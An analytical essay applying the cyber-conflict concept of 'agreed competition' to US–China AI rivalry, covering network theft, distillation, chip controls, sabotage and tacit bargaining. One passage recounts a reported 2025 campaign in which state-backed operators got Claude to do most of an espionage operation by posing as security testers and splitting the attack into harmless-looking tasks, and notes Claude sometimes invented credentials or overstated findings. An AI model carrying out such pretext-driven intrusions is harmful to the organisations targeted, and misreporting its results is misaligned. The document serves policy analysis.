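# Agreed competition as a model for US–China rivalry in AI

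## What agreed competition means and where the idea came from

Agreed competition is a term from the study of cyber conflict for rival states constantly working against each other through theft, disruption and propaganda, while stopping short of anything equivalent to an armed attack. No treaty sets this limit. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American scholars, introduced the term in 2018 to describe what they saw in cyberspace. The United States and China now also compete over artificial intelligence, and the idea offers one way to think about how they could do so without going to war. However, the two scholars developed it for computer networks and doubted that it would apply well elsewhere, so any conclusions about AI are inferences from their work rather than claims they made.

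### The worry about a more active strategy

Fischerkeller worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre that advises the Pentagon. Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, had been the first scholar-in-residence at the National Security Agency and at US Cyber Command, which runs American military operations in cyberspace. Officials consulted him and others while drafting the core concepts of a new strategy for Cyber Command. Both men were therefore close to the strategy their paper supports, though the paper carries the usual disclaimer that the views are their own.

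In early 2018, U.S. Cyber Command adopted a strategy of persistent engagement. Its *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, usually known as the Command Vision, committed American operators to contesting adversaries continuously and as close as possible to where those adversaries worked. Until then, the Pentagon had followed what its 2015 cyber strategy called a "doctrine of restraint", under which it built capabilities, held them back, and threatened to use them if there was a serious attack.

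This raised the fear that if American operators set out every day to cause rivals friction and uncertainty, each side might hit back a little harder each time. The Command Vision's section on risks covered the strain on scarce specialists and the accusation that the United States was militarising cyberspace, but it did not mention escalation. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, called this a notable omission. They concluded that the fear of an uncontrollable spiral was unwarranted, and used the concept of agreed competition to explain why.

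The term dates from that paper, which the Institute for Defense Analyses published in May 2018. The term appeared that November on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, and reached a wide audience through three more essays there between February and June 2019.

### Kahn's agreed battle

The idea draws on *On Escalation*, a 1965 book by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The book is best known for its 44-rung ladder from minor crisis to all-out war. Kahn's typical case is a limited conflict that either side could win by trying harder, provided the other did not match the increase. In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, he wrote that each side holds back mostly because it fears the other will react or overreact, not because of the drawbacks of the escalation itself.

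Kahn used the term "agreed battle", which he credited to Max Singer, for a conflict in which both sides in fact accept limits. He used "agreed" loosely. The two sides need not share a full understanding of the limits, intend to keep to them forever, or see themselves as trading one restraint for another. They can still learn over time which moves fall within the rules and which are escalation.

Kahn saw two ways to gain an advantage in such a conflict. One is to threaten to exceed its limits, or let the risk of that grow, until the other side gives ground. Deterrence, red lines and brinkmanship all work this way. The other way is to stay within the limits and exploit whatever the current level of conflict offers. Strategists spent the following decades on the first and, in Fischerkeller and Harknett's view, all but forgot the second. Fischerkeller and Harknett base their concept on the second.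 They argue that rivals in cyberspace mostly seek advantage within the limits and seldom threaten to exceed them.

Agreed competition adapts Kahn's agreed battle, a limited conflict that might escalate, to continuous competition that stays entirely below armed conflict.

Some later writers wrongly credit agreed competition to Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the same years as Kahn. Healey and Snyder (2026), for example, refer in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* to "Thomas Schelling's concept of agreed competition and tacit bargaining". Agreed competition is Kahn's idea and describes a conflict with unspoken limits. Schelling's term was tacit bargaining, the way rivals reach an understanding through actions and restraint when they cannot or will not negotiate. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit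 Bargaining*, borrowed it to explain how those limits form: each side acts in a recognisable pattern, so that the other can see what it is choosing not to do.

### From networks to restraint

Fischerkeller and Harknett's explanation of why states would settle into this kind of competition in cyberspace starts with interconnectedness, which they call the network's core feature. On land, borders keep states apart and contact is occasional, but online a state and its rivals can reach each other at any moment. Cyber Command calls this condition "constant contact."

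Miller and Pollard (2019), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, doubt the premise of interconnectedness. They point out that classified networks and China's Great Firewall already divide cyberspace into segments, and that the air and the sea are if anything more continuous. The objection is serious because the argument starts from interconnectedness, but a network does not have to be seamless for rivals to get into most of it.

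Constant contact matters more because defences do not stay effective. Technology changes, new weaknesses appear, and the Command Vision warns that no capability works indefinitely and no advantage is permanent. Intrusions also require few resources, and access to a system can remain useful for a long time. A state that waits for an attack before responding will therefore keep falling behind. On this account, a state stays secure by continuously finding its own weaknesses before a rival does and exploiting the rival's. Harknett (2018), in *United States Cyber Command's New Vision*, stressed that by initiative he meant staying one step ahead, which is not the same as going on the offensive.

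A single intrusion rarely changes much between great powers, but a campaign of them can produce gains that once required a war, or at least the threat of one. The authors' leading example is China's theft of data from American defence contractors, including data on the F-35 fighter. They expect such theft to cut the cost of foreign weapons, speed up their development and help engineers design countermeasures. North Korea's thefts through SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international transfers, probably helped pay for its nuclear programme.

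This also explains why states hold back. If a state can shift the balance of power by quietly accumulating gains, it doesn't need a destructive attack. The authors expect a cyberwar to be long and expensive, with few lasting gains. Starting one would also cross the armed-attack threshold, the level of harm at which a state may claim self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and the victim could then respond with conventional weapons. They also cite James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who argues that today's challengers want to weaken American dominance and build up their own regions without fighting the United States, and that wrecking its infrastructure does little for either aim.

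In the public record, cyber operations are common and destructive ones are rare. That pattern fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one. Healey and Snyder note that great powers have avoided attacking one another directly by any means for decades. The apparent stability of cyberspace may therefore result more from general geopolitics than from anything about networks.

### The bounds and the moves inside them

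Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, defined the bounds of agreed competition exactly. It includes everything from operational restraint, by which they mean inactivity, up to but not including operations with effects equivalent to an armed attack.

Whether an operation breaches the ceiling of agreed competition depends on its effects, so a brazen theft of secrets can stay below the ceiling while a discreet act of sabotage breaches it. The 2018 paper treats physical damage as the mark of a breach and gives three cases: a 2008 pipeline explosion in Turkey, which it attributes to a cyber operation; Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz; and an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, that left operators unable to shut down a blast furnace properly. None of these set off a spiral of escalation,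 and in the paper's interpretation the parties went back to ordinary competition afterwards. This is encouraging, but it rests on only three cases.

Kahn listed three ways of stepping up a limited conflict and assumed that all of them were escalation. The agreed competition model redefines each one to describe moves below the ceiling in a setting where territory matters little.

| Move | In Kahn | In cyberspace | Example |
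|---|---|---|---|
| Widening | A larger geographical area | More systems affected | Russian social media campaigns that targeted small groups within foreign populations, on a large scale |
| Compounding | Allies or clients drawn in | More outside parties whose systems an operation uses or affects | Passing through one organisation's network to get into another's |
| Intensification | More equipment, new equipment or new kinds of target | Effects that are more frequent, longer, more damaging or more visible | The flood of traffic against Estonian government websites in 2007 |

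The cyberattacks on Estonia show how far competition can intensify without crossing the threshold of armed conflict. The attackers launched 1,000 assaults on the first day and 2,000 an hour on the second. The attacks lasted 23 days and came from as many as 85,000 systems. The campaign then petered out, and no wider conflict followed.

The authors have not treated intensification consistently. In the 2018 paper, normal competition consists of widening and compounding, while intensification is the route to escalation, necessary for it but not sufficient, as Estonia shows. By February 2019 they were listing all three moves as ways of seeking advantage short of armed conflict, without remarking on the change. This matters for interpreting a rival's behaviour, because a jump in the tempo or damage of operations is a warning sign under the earlier version but may be normal competition under the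 later one.

A few months later, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition*, distinguished more sharply between interaction and escalation. Competitive interaction means increases or decreases in the scope, scale and intensity of campaigns by a state that intends to keep the effects short of armed conflict. Escalation means increases, or threats of increases, by a state that intends to cause effects equivalent to an armed attack. Both definitions depend on intent, which a rival cannot observe directly. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept, however, that a state can escalate by accident or through misreading.

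Fischerkeller and Harknett also use "escalation" more narrowly than most people do. Miller and Pollard apply the word to North Korea's 2014 hack of Sony Entertainment and China's theft of intellectual property, and they note that "legal harassment" is the seventh rung of Kahn's own ladder. Fischerkeller and Harknett's finding that cyber competition seldom escalates therefore comes partly from their definition, under which a campaign of theft could grow tenfold and still count as interaction rather than escalation. They can fairly claim that states have seldom gone through the ceiling, which is a more modest but still useful finding.

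### What "agreed" does not mean

Miller and Pollard thought the word "agreed" would sound like approval, even though it does not mean that here. In their view, Chinese theft and Russian election meddling are hostile acts, and calling them an agreed competition makes it harder for Washington to rally allies against them. Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that the term describes what states do without judging it. States "do not have to like this game, but they should not deny its existence". Their reply answers the objection logically but may not solve the diplomatic problem, because governments and the public will hear the everyday meaning of the word.

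Nor does "agreed" mean a shared rulebook. The authors hold that states already understand the outer bounds, while the rules about acceptable conduct inside them are still forming. Those rules need not be the same for both sides, and nobody has to accept them at the outset. (The February 2019 essay gives this last point inside a quotation from Kahn. In the 2018 paper nearly the same sentence appears in the authors' own voice, in a footnote that cites him, so it is safer to treat it as their reading of Kahn.)

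Scholars disagree about how much the inner rules forbid so far. Max Smeets, another scholar of cyber conflict, accepted the term "agreed competition" but argued that states tolerate competition only in a very small part of cyberspace, since the United States plainly objects to most of what its rivals do there. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'*, think the space for agreed competition is wide. They say that American operators who fight back against a campaign are making a move in the competition, which does not place the campaign out of bounds. They see little that states have tacitly ruled out apart from the equivalent of an armed attack.

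Their one candidate for an inner rule comes from North Korea's theft of currency, which the United States tries to stop. On the public evidence, both countries avoid operations that would corrupt the integrity of a currency itself and so endanger the world's financial system. The example shows how hard it is to identify a tacit agreement, because North Korea has its own reasons for wanting the money it steals to keep its value. Healey and Snyder make the general point that each side's own prudence can keep a competition within limits without any agreement. Kahn's definition covers that case too, because it requires only that both sides accept the limits in practice. A competition may therefore be "agreed" only in the sense that the two sides' separate calculations happen to match.

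### Persistent engagement and the 2022 book

Agreed competition is a description of the contest, and persistent engagement is one strategy for fighting it. It is possible to accept one without the other. Miller and Pollard, for instance, endorse the strategy but reject the concept. Under the strategy, the United States makes its own networks more resilient and also disrupts adversaries before they reach American systems, which Cyber Command calls defending forward. According to press reports, the command interfered with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian group that ran social media campaigns, around the 2018 US elections. The Federal Bureau of Investigation has taken a similar approach, removing code that a Chinese hacking group had planted on hundreds of servers.

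Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that rivals learn the rules through repeated encounters, so a more active United States will help settle what counts as acceptable as well as blunt attacks. The Command Vision makes the same prediction about what counts as acceptable. Fischerkeller and Harknett also warn that one side's lasting success could give the other a reason to break out of agreed competition.

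In 2022 they broadened the argument into a book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*, with Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command. Goldman had led the team that wrote the Command Vision, according to the biographical note to Goldman's *Persistent Engagement and the Private Sector*. The three summarised the book in *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest. Nuclear security, they write, depends on the absence of action and the threat of an assured response. Conventional security depends on occasional action, in crises and wars. In cyberspace a state has to act continuously and keep the initiative, and it succeeds when its rivals' operations no longer have strategic effects, whether or not the rivals still want to try. All this activity takes place within agreed competition as long as it stays below armed attack. In 2026 Cyber Command still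 described itself as persistently engaged.

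## Whether the AI rivalry has the structure the theory needs

In February 2019, Fischerkeller and Harknett limited agreed competition to cyberspace, the only arena where they see constant contact. Elsewhere contact is episodic, because borders divide the land, the sea and the air. Outer space has no borders, but each country's systems there aren't connected to any other country's. In these arenas, a government can hold its forces in reserve and get its way by threatening to use them, which makes escalation the sensible strategy.

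They also exclude gray-zone conflict, a loose term for hostile activity between peace and declared war. Contact in such conflict is also episodic, and the upper limit on violence is higher. Their example is the American occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1965 and 1966, which writers on the gray zone treat as a typical case. It involved more than 40,000 troops, armed attacks and deaths, and went well past the armed-attack threshold.

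Great-power competition as a whole comes closer to having the structure the theory needs. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that it has similar tacit bounds and that the great powers have good reason to seek advantage without war. But it lacks the structural disincentive to escalate, which they attribute to interconnectedness, so they see "only limited applications" for the concept at that scale.

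The AI rivalry falls on both sides of this line. Anyone with an internet connection can try to reach an American model, but chips have to be physically shipped and data centres sit within a country's borders. No published work appears to apply agreed competition to AI by name, so applying the concept to this rivalry is an inference.

### Miller and Pollard's wider version

In April 2019 Miller and Pollard, a former undersecretary of defense and a former intelligence officer, objected that the concept was too narrow because cyber operations make little sense apart from the politics behind them. China's online theft of intellectual property is part of a campaign that also uses front companies, research partnerships, coercive trade practices and human agents. Iran's attacks on Gulf energy companies and Western banks in 2012 and 2013 were partly a response to Stuxnet and to oil sanctions.

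Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that June. They accepted that cyber campaigns achieve more in combination with other means, but held that agreed competition does not describe those other means. They also gave most weight to the daily, non-coercive operations that rivals use to shift the balance of power, whereas Miller and Pollard gave it to competition that risks escalation. Their reply keeps the concept coherent, but only by leaving out much of what a government has to deal with.

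The two sides also disagreed about policy. Miller and Pollard feared that a cyber-only concept would steer officials towards cyber-only responses, when sanctions, indictments or even military action might work better. Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that the United States already used other instruments and had no reason to stop. It had indicted Chinese nationals, intelligence officers and a state-owned company after diplomacy curbed commercial theft only briefly, and Fischerkeller and Harknett did not regard the indictments as escalation. They also rejected the complaint that "agreed" seems to license hostile acts, saying they used the word to describe conduct without approving it.

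Miller and Pollard pointed out that Fischerkeller and Harknett had advised a state with a lasting advantage to hold back, in case the losing side escalated. They said this advice brings deterrence back into a theory that had dismissed it. In their reply, Fischerkeller and Harknett listed American military strength among the reasons why rivals stay below armed attack. If they are right, some of the restraint comes from outside cyberspace and should protect AI data centres as well as networks.

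Miller and Pollard keep the term "agreed competition" but change what it covers. On their account, states take part in several agreed competitions at once, each spanning cyberspace, trade, diplomacy and military affairs. The United States and China, for example, have an agreed economic competition, with some of its rules written into trade law. Stealing intellectual property breaks those rules, whether the thief is a hacker or an employee. The two countries also compete for influence abroad, where the rules forbid coercing or manipulating other states. Miller and Pollard call such breaches hostile acts, which they place between fair competition and armed aggression.

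This version suits AI better, because a move in one arena often prompts a response in another. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, partly to make up for the chips that Washington denies them. A cyber-only concept would cover distillation but not the chip controls. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a similar case about AI's effects on warfare, state power, bioethics and catastrophic risk. The same technology underlies all four, so a policy aimed at one will affect the others.

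The wider version explains less, however. Fischerkeller and Harknett give a reason why rivals hold back, whereas Miller and Pollard mostly sort actions into fair and hostile. Miller and Pollard also set a lower limit on what counts as agreed competition, which excludes data theft, though the original version easily includes it. For AI, it seems best to use Miller and Pollard's wider scope and keep Fischerkeller and Harknett's limit at armed attack. Neither pair proposed that combination, and it works only if the original explanation still holds outside cyberspace.

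### Four questions for five kinds of move

Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that constant contact produces gains that add up, and that these give states a shared reason to stay under the ceiling. They also assume that the actors are states. The table lists inferences about whether each of these conditions holds for five kinds of move in the AI rivalry.

| Move | Constant contact? | Do small gains accumulate? | Shared reason to stay under the ceiling? | Are states acting? | Fit |
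|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion and theft of model weights | Yes | Yes, but one theft could be worth a great deal | Yes | Often | Good |
| AI-assisted espionage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though companies do much of the defending | Good |
| Distillation | Nearly, while American companies sell access | Yes | Yes, but companies have little means of breaching it | Mostly companies | Partial |
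| Chip export controls | No | Yes, over years | Yes, but not because of networks | Yes | Only in the wider version |
| Physical sabotage of data centres | No | Hardly | The act itself can breach the ceiling | Probably | None |

### Intrusion and espionage

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Fischerkeller and Harknett count China's online theft of intellectual property as agreed competition, so a theft of weights would count too. But they expect gains to accumulate over many intrusions, each of which changes little, and a theft of weights might not fit that pattern. Engineers need years to exploit stolen aircraft designs, but they could use stolen weights at once. Still, leading models go out of date within months, so the thief would have to keep stealing new ones, which is the kind of continuous campaign the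 theory describes.

AI-assisted espionage fits the theory more easily. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 of them, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

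The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

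Anthropic called the campaign a significant escalation from earlier misuse. In Fischerkeller and Harknett's terms, it was competitive interaction rather than escalation, because the group reached more systems, worked faster and stole information, but stayed far below the level of armed attack.

Newer cases are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, again describes suspected state-sponsored groups among those misusing Claude. The company's analysts worry less about AI producing new exploits in bulk than about attackers working faster and more widely at every stage, with fewer resources. If they are right, AI strengthens the theory's premises, because any state can run continuous operations with fewer resources.

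### Distillation

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

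Contact here is close to constant, but it depends on American companies continuing to sell access, which they already restrict by region. Chinese developers get round the restrictions by using grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams. When a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. Cutting off direct access would not end distillation either. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with the models, which is harder to stop.

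The gains are small, and they add up. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train one of Alibaba's models further. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach attracts developers who are short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it repeatedly.

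Accounts differ on how much distillation has narrowed the gap. The NSA, CISA and FBI consider it the core of the six companies' development strategy, and an American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

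The dispute over distillation is about whether it is fair, since nobody disputes that it falls below the armed-attack threshold. It is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reported, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation can also be hard to distinguish from intrusion. That September, Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of attempting to extract Claude's capabilities by hacking, according to *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026).

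The defence that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looks much like persistent engagement. They advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, who keep their access but get less useful data. In cyberspace, Cyber Command would impose that kind of friction, but here the government has asked companies to do it.

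### Chip controls

Export controls work by denying contact. A government decides who may buy, and a seller without a licence cannot ship. This is the division by sovereign authority that Fischerkeller and Harknett say sets other arenas apart from cyberspace.

The latest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and closes a way round the older ones. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop companies from using such remote arrangements to get around existing restrictions. The law firm's summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

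- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the rule's measure of computing power, at one data centre or across several linked ones.
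- Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because of the risk of diversion to China, although buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

The rivalry has some features of agreed competition. Washington has tightened these controls in steps since October 2022, with some reversals, and hopes they will cumulatively limit China's ability to build advanced AI. The moves also continue alongside diplomacy. Washington announced the November rule the same week the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen. Extending the controls to data centres in third countries resembles what Fischerkeller and Harknett call compounding.

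The method is different, though. Fischerkeller and Harknett describe rivals who work anonymously and exploit weaknesses without making threats. Export controls are public, and the 90-day clause is an open threat, although it is aimed at data-centre operators, not Beijing. The controls stay far below armed attack, but networks are not the reason. They fit Miller and Pollard's account of economic competition, in which the two countries dispute the rules without expecting war.

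Chip controls also prompt the other moves. Reuters concluded that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers use American capabilities without owning the chips. According to the headline of Martindale's article, China has in turn warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its models. A government that looked only at cyberspace would miss that chip controls are one of the main causes of Chinese distillation.

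### Sabotage

Physical damage breaches the ceiling, so bombing or burning down a data centre is outside agreed competition. So is a cyber operation that destroys the machines by wrecking their cooling system. Corrupting a training run or slowing it down for a few days would probably remain inside, though the two sides could easily disagree about this kind of lesser sabotage.

Physical sabotage fails on the other questions as well. The saboteur must get people or weapons to a particular building, so contact is episodic. A destroyed data centre is a single large loss, with little of the quiet accumulation that makes restraint worthwhile. Threatening such an attack to deter a rival also falls outside agreed competition, since Fischerkeller and Harknett count threats of armed-attack effects as escalation.

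### When companies make the moves

Cyber conflict between governments also involves private companies, which own many of the networks that states attack. But those companies are mostly victims, or owners of the systems on which states compete, while AI companies take many of the competitive actions themselves.

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that this difference matters little in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work, and he concludes that the state can use any Chinese company as its instrument. He concedes that practical friction slows the military's adoption of civilian technology, but says a company has no legal or political way to refuse.

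That establishes what Beijing could order, but not what it has ordered. The NSA, CISA and FBI say only that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to AsiaOne, official Chinese documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models. The evidence of state involvement is clearer in military research. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes more than 80 papers and patents showing that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On this evidence, Beijing tolerates and benefits from commercial distillation, and some of its own institutions also distil American models.

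American companies have more independence and do much of what the theory assigns to governments. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign, banned the accounts over ten days and notified the victims and the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic write the terms of acceptable use for their models. Washington has often held back. Remler noted in June 2026 that it had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024.

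This weakens the theory in two ways. A company that distils a competitor's model cannot launch an armed attack, so the fact that it doesn't launch one is not evidence of an agreement between states. Tacit bargaining also requires each government to see the other's restraint as a choice. If Anthropic closes a set of Chinese accounts, Beijing cannot easily tell whether the closures are American policy, a company's attempt to protect its revenue, or a routine security measure. Washington has the same difficulty when a Chinese developer appears to send fewer queries, because Beijing may have ordered the reduction or the developer may have found a better way to hide them.

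Chip controls are easier to interpret because a government writes them and can change them. If the two countries wanted to trade looser chip rules for less distillation, Washington could do its part by amending a regulation. Beijing would have to make at least six competing companies give up a technique that saves them time and money, and then find a way to show that they had stopped.

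## Which limits the two rivals could reach without a treaty

Trading looser chip rules for less distillation would require negotiators, a written agreement and a way to check compliance. Governments that distrust each other seldom reach such agreements, but they can still settle on limits by watching each other's actions. Kahn observed that in wars that stayed limited, each side came to recognise which moves were within the rules, but he did not explain how.

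In a solo paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses in November 2018, Fischerkeller used Schelling's work on tacit bargaining to fill that gap. The paper is much more detailed than the Lawfare essay with the same main title that he and Harknett published that month. The paper is about cyber operations, so everything below about AI limits is an inference from it.

### How rivals reach unspoken limits

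Schelling started from the interests that enemies share. In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid false alarms and panic, and neither wanted a third country to drag it into a war. They could also save money by not taking measures that would cancel each other out. None of this required trust, and Schelling thought rivals would find it hard to reach any real understanding unless they openly acknowledged their distrust.

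Schelling's example is a set of unspoken traffic rules for patrolling bombers. American bombers stayed on one side of certain lines, which the Soviets could presumably recognise and probably monitor to some extent. As far as he knew, nobody announced the rules, and American crews just followed them, perhaps conspicuously. Planners may have chosen lines whose meaning was easy to see. The two countries also refrained from jamming each other's military communications and from fighting a secret war of attrition under the sea.

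Schelling noticed that these understandings concerned what the United States did with its weapons more than which weapons it had. That makes sense, because a rival can see a bomber turn back at a line but needs inspectors to count the bombers in a hangar. The same reasoning favours limits on how countries use their AI models over limits on which models they build.

Fischerkeller divides Schelling's idea into focal points and boundary conditions. A focal point is a feature or convention on which rivals' expectations converge, and a boundary condition is the range of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour attached to it. For the ceiling of agreed competition, the focal point is the UN Charter's rules on force and self-defence, and the boundary condition is that no state causes effects equivalent to an armed attack. Rivals can agree on a focal point and still disagree about which behaviour it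 allows. Fischerkeller expects some of these disagreements to continue but does not think they must lead to war.

### What makes a limit workable

Because rivals reach these limits without discussing them, Schelling thought that only certain kinds would work. Fischerkeller takes his requirements over for cyberspace. They come down to four tests:

- **Simple.** The limit has few conditions, and nobody has drawn it so selectively that it catches one activity and spares a similar one.
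- **Qualitative.** It separates different kinds of thing, like land and water or the two sides of a border.
- **Anchored in a convention.** It uses a tradition or precedent that both sides already know, even one that favours one of them or inconveniences both.
- **Visible when broken.** A breach is an "overt and dramatic act", after which both sides risk finding no other limit to fall back on.

Schelling's argument about nuclear weapons shows why differences of degree make poor limits when rivals have no treaty. The weapons came in a continuous range of sizes, and armies could deliver them in many ways against many targets. A line between permitted small weapons and forbidden large ones could go anywhere, so an adversary had no reason to expect it in one place over another. The limit that stood out was not using nuclear weapons at all.

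A limit can pass these tests and still be lopsided. One of Fischerkeller's examples is a ban on botnets, networks of hijacked computers. It would hurt Russia most, because Russian campaigns rely on them, but the FBI and British intelligence have used them too. Rivals may also want different things from the same focal point. Fischerkeller suggests that China might tolerate foreign spying on the systems behind its Great Firewall but would resist any attempt to disable or corrupt them.

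Rivals may only be able to find a limit by trial and error. Schelling compared this to a test vote in a legislature, which members hold to find out where everyone stands. Even if a proposed limit fails, both sides can learn from it where to look next.

### Why American cyber policy failed the tests

In December 2015 the White House told Congress that its policy on deterring cyberattacks would be "nuanced and graduated" and would stay ambiguous about what would trigger a response. The ambiguity was deliberate, since a rival who knows exactly what would trigger a response can stop just short of it. But ambiguity is a serious fault in tacit bargaining, because a rival must be able to tell where a limit is before settling on it.

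Fischerkeller then examined two executive orders on sanctions, from 2015 and 2016, and a 2018 House bill that combined and extended their language. The bill listed six kinds of cyber activity that would count as a critical threat. Four depended on the word "significant" or "significantly", as in a "significant disruption" to a network. The other two covered "destabilizing" the financial sector and "interfering with or undermining" elections, which are also matters of degree.

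He thought the list had grown in response to events. The clause on trade secrets, for example, followed large-scale Chinese theft, and the clause on elections followed Russia's campaign in 2016. Each addition was reasonable, but the result was a list of past grievances with no clear limit for rivals to observe, so he recommended starting again.

His own examples are much blunter. Besides the botnet ban, he suggested banning all cyber operations against the global financial infrastructure and the networks that control nuclear weapons. He offered these as illustrations of the method, not as policy.

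### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi committed their governments not to conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. Fischerkeller calls this the most significant explicit agreement with China on activity below armed conflict. Later evidence suggested that hackers based in China had continued to steal from American businesses, universities and defence companies. Fischerkeller thinks explicit bargaining was the wrong process for this kind of competition, and he does not fault the American diplomats.

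Healey and Snyder, by contrast, credit sustained American political pressure on China with one of the steepest drops in any adversary's cyber activity. In 2013 Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon, publicly warned that Chinese cyber theft put overall relations at risk. China later cut these operations drastically, according to senior American cyber officials and the security company FireEye.

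These accounts are compatible on the facts. Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote in 2019 that the agreement did not curb theft "in a sustained way", which leaves room for a temporary fall. But if diplomatic pressure produced one, explicit bargaining was not simply the wrong process, and it may have worked for as long as Washington kept up the pressure.

The limit may also have been poorly chosen. The two presidents ruled out theft for commercial gain but not other spying, so whether a theft broke the agreement depended on the thief's purpose. A stolen aircraft design can help both an air force and a manufacturer. The word "knowingly" added a second condition that outsiders could not check. Such a limit fails Schelling's tests even if two presidents announce it.

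Miller and Pollard objected more simply that states cheat. They pointed to continuing Chinese theft, and to Russian ships and aircraft that manoeuvred dangerously even though the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement forbids it. They added that a limit on hacking alone would achieve little if China could get the same secrets by coercing companies.

Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that states cheat on both tacit and explicit agreements, so cheating is not an argument against agreed competition in particular. They also argued that persistent engagement puts the United States in a better position to anticipate and blunt violations. Their reply works for violations on networks but helps less with those inside a military command post or a laboratory, where some breaches of an AI limit would happen.

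### What the two governments have said about AI

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after their presidents agreed in San Francisco the previous November to hold a dialogue, according to Fudan University. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written shortly before the two countries' May 2026 summit, describes this affirmation as perhaps the most important commitment of all.

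Trump and Xi agreed at that summit to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they set up the dialogue and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. The governments published separate, slightly different texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promised another exchange by November, while Beijing called it AI and promised one in November. The wording on AI provides for talks and a channel but doesn't restrict what either country may do. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight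 deliverables and understandings* (2026).

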